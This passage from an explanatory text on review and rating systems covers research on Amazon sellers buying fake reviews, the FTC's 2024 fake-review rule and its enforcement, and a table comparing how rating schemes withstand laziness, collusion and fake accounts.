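Amazon sellers have used this weakness on a large scale. They recruit people in private Facebook groups to buy a product and leave a positive review for compensation. *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) covers about 1,500 products that research assistants found in such groups over nine months.

After a seller began recruiting, the number of new reviews per week nearly doubled, and their average rating rose from 4.3 to a peak of 4.5 stars. The effect on ratings began to fade after about two weeks. Sales rose from about 16 to 20 units a week, and the products moved up in Amazon's search results and stayed higher for several weeks.

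Part of the rise in sales came from price cuts and extra advertising, which many sellers introduced at the same time. To isolate the effect of the fake reviews, He and colleagues used a period in March 2020 when Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual. Sellers who had recruited reviewers just before or during the deletions got little benefit from the fake reviews, so their products could serve as a comparison group. The researchers estimate that fake reviews improved a product's sales rank by about 16 percent.

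He et al. conclude that the sellers who bought reviews were mostly promoting poor products and misleading customers. The bought reviews could have been harmless if they had mostly helped good new products find their first customers. But in the eight weeks after recruitment stopped, the average of new ratings fell from 4.4 to 4.1 stars, and the share of one-star reviews rose sharply. Some fall was inevitable once the bought reviews ended, but 4.1 is below the 4.3 that products averaged before the recruitment posts.

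### Official rules

Laws can add penalties that the site cannot impose. A US rule on consumer reviews took effect on October 21, 2024. According to Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026), it bans fake reviews, paying for reviews on the condition that they are positive or negative, and undisclosed reviews by company insiders. It also covers company-run review sites presented as independent, suppressing bad reviews, and fake followers on social media.

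The rule also covers star ratings without text. Goodwin's *FTC Publishes New Rule Banning Fake Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) explains that a business is liable for creating or selling a review if it "knew or should have known" the review was false. The rule doesn't ban paying people for ratings when the payment doesn't depend on the score, as in the ferry experiment.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the rule and can seek up to $53,088 per violation. If each false rating counted as a violation, a one-in-a-thousand chance of the full penalty would add about $53 to its expected cost. That is far more than a fake rating costs in the agent registry, but the penalty's effect depends on the chance of enforcement, just as the effect of checks depends on $p$.

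Enforcement started slowly. On December 22, 2025, the FTC sent letters to ten companies about possible violations, which KJK's *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026) describes as the agency's first coordinated public warning. The letters were not findings that anyone had broken the rule. DLA Piper (2025) reports that the agency also canceled an earlier settlement with Rytr, a company whose AI writing tools included one for generating customer reviews.

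A much larger case followed in November 2026, when the clothing retailer Shein agreed to pay $100 million to settle FTC allegations that it had misled customers about delivery times, the origin of its cotton and the authenticity of its reviews (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*). Shein did not admit liability, but the settlement bars it from suppressing negative reviews. The payment covers all the allegations, so it doesn't show what misconduct over reviews alone would cost.

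### Four threats compared

No scheme in the table handles all four threats, and fake accounts weaken every scheme unless new accounts are expensive or hard to get.

| Scheme | Laziness | One rater with a stake | Colluding group | Fake accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | No protection | Can exaggerate to the end of the scale | Each extra false rating moves the score | As damaging as a group of the same size |
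| Median | No protection | Can move the score only as far as a neighboring rating | Needs about half of all ratings for full control, fewer for one step | As damaging as a group of the same size |
| Peer prediction with one reference rater | Rewards effort if others make an effort | Works only if the payment outweighs the stake | Can earn more by giving identical reports | Can collect payments for agreeing with one another |
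| Multi-item rule | Pays nothing for giving everything the same mark | Works only if the payment outweighs the stake | Can earn more by following a shared cue | Can earn more by repeating the same coin tosses |
| Random checks | Work if checks are frequent enough or rewards large enough | Reduce exaggeration but may not end it | Work, because agreement with others earns nothing | Fail if the owner can abandon accounts without paying |
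| Tree of raters | Works with a few checks and large penalties | Works only if the penalty outweighs the stake | Can cheat if members find out which items they share | Can cheat if one account supervises another |
| Weight based on past ratings | Gives a reason for care only to raters who want influence | Can build up trust and then misuse it | Can take over once it shapes the consensus | May start with little weight but can build good records |
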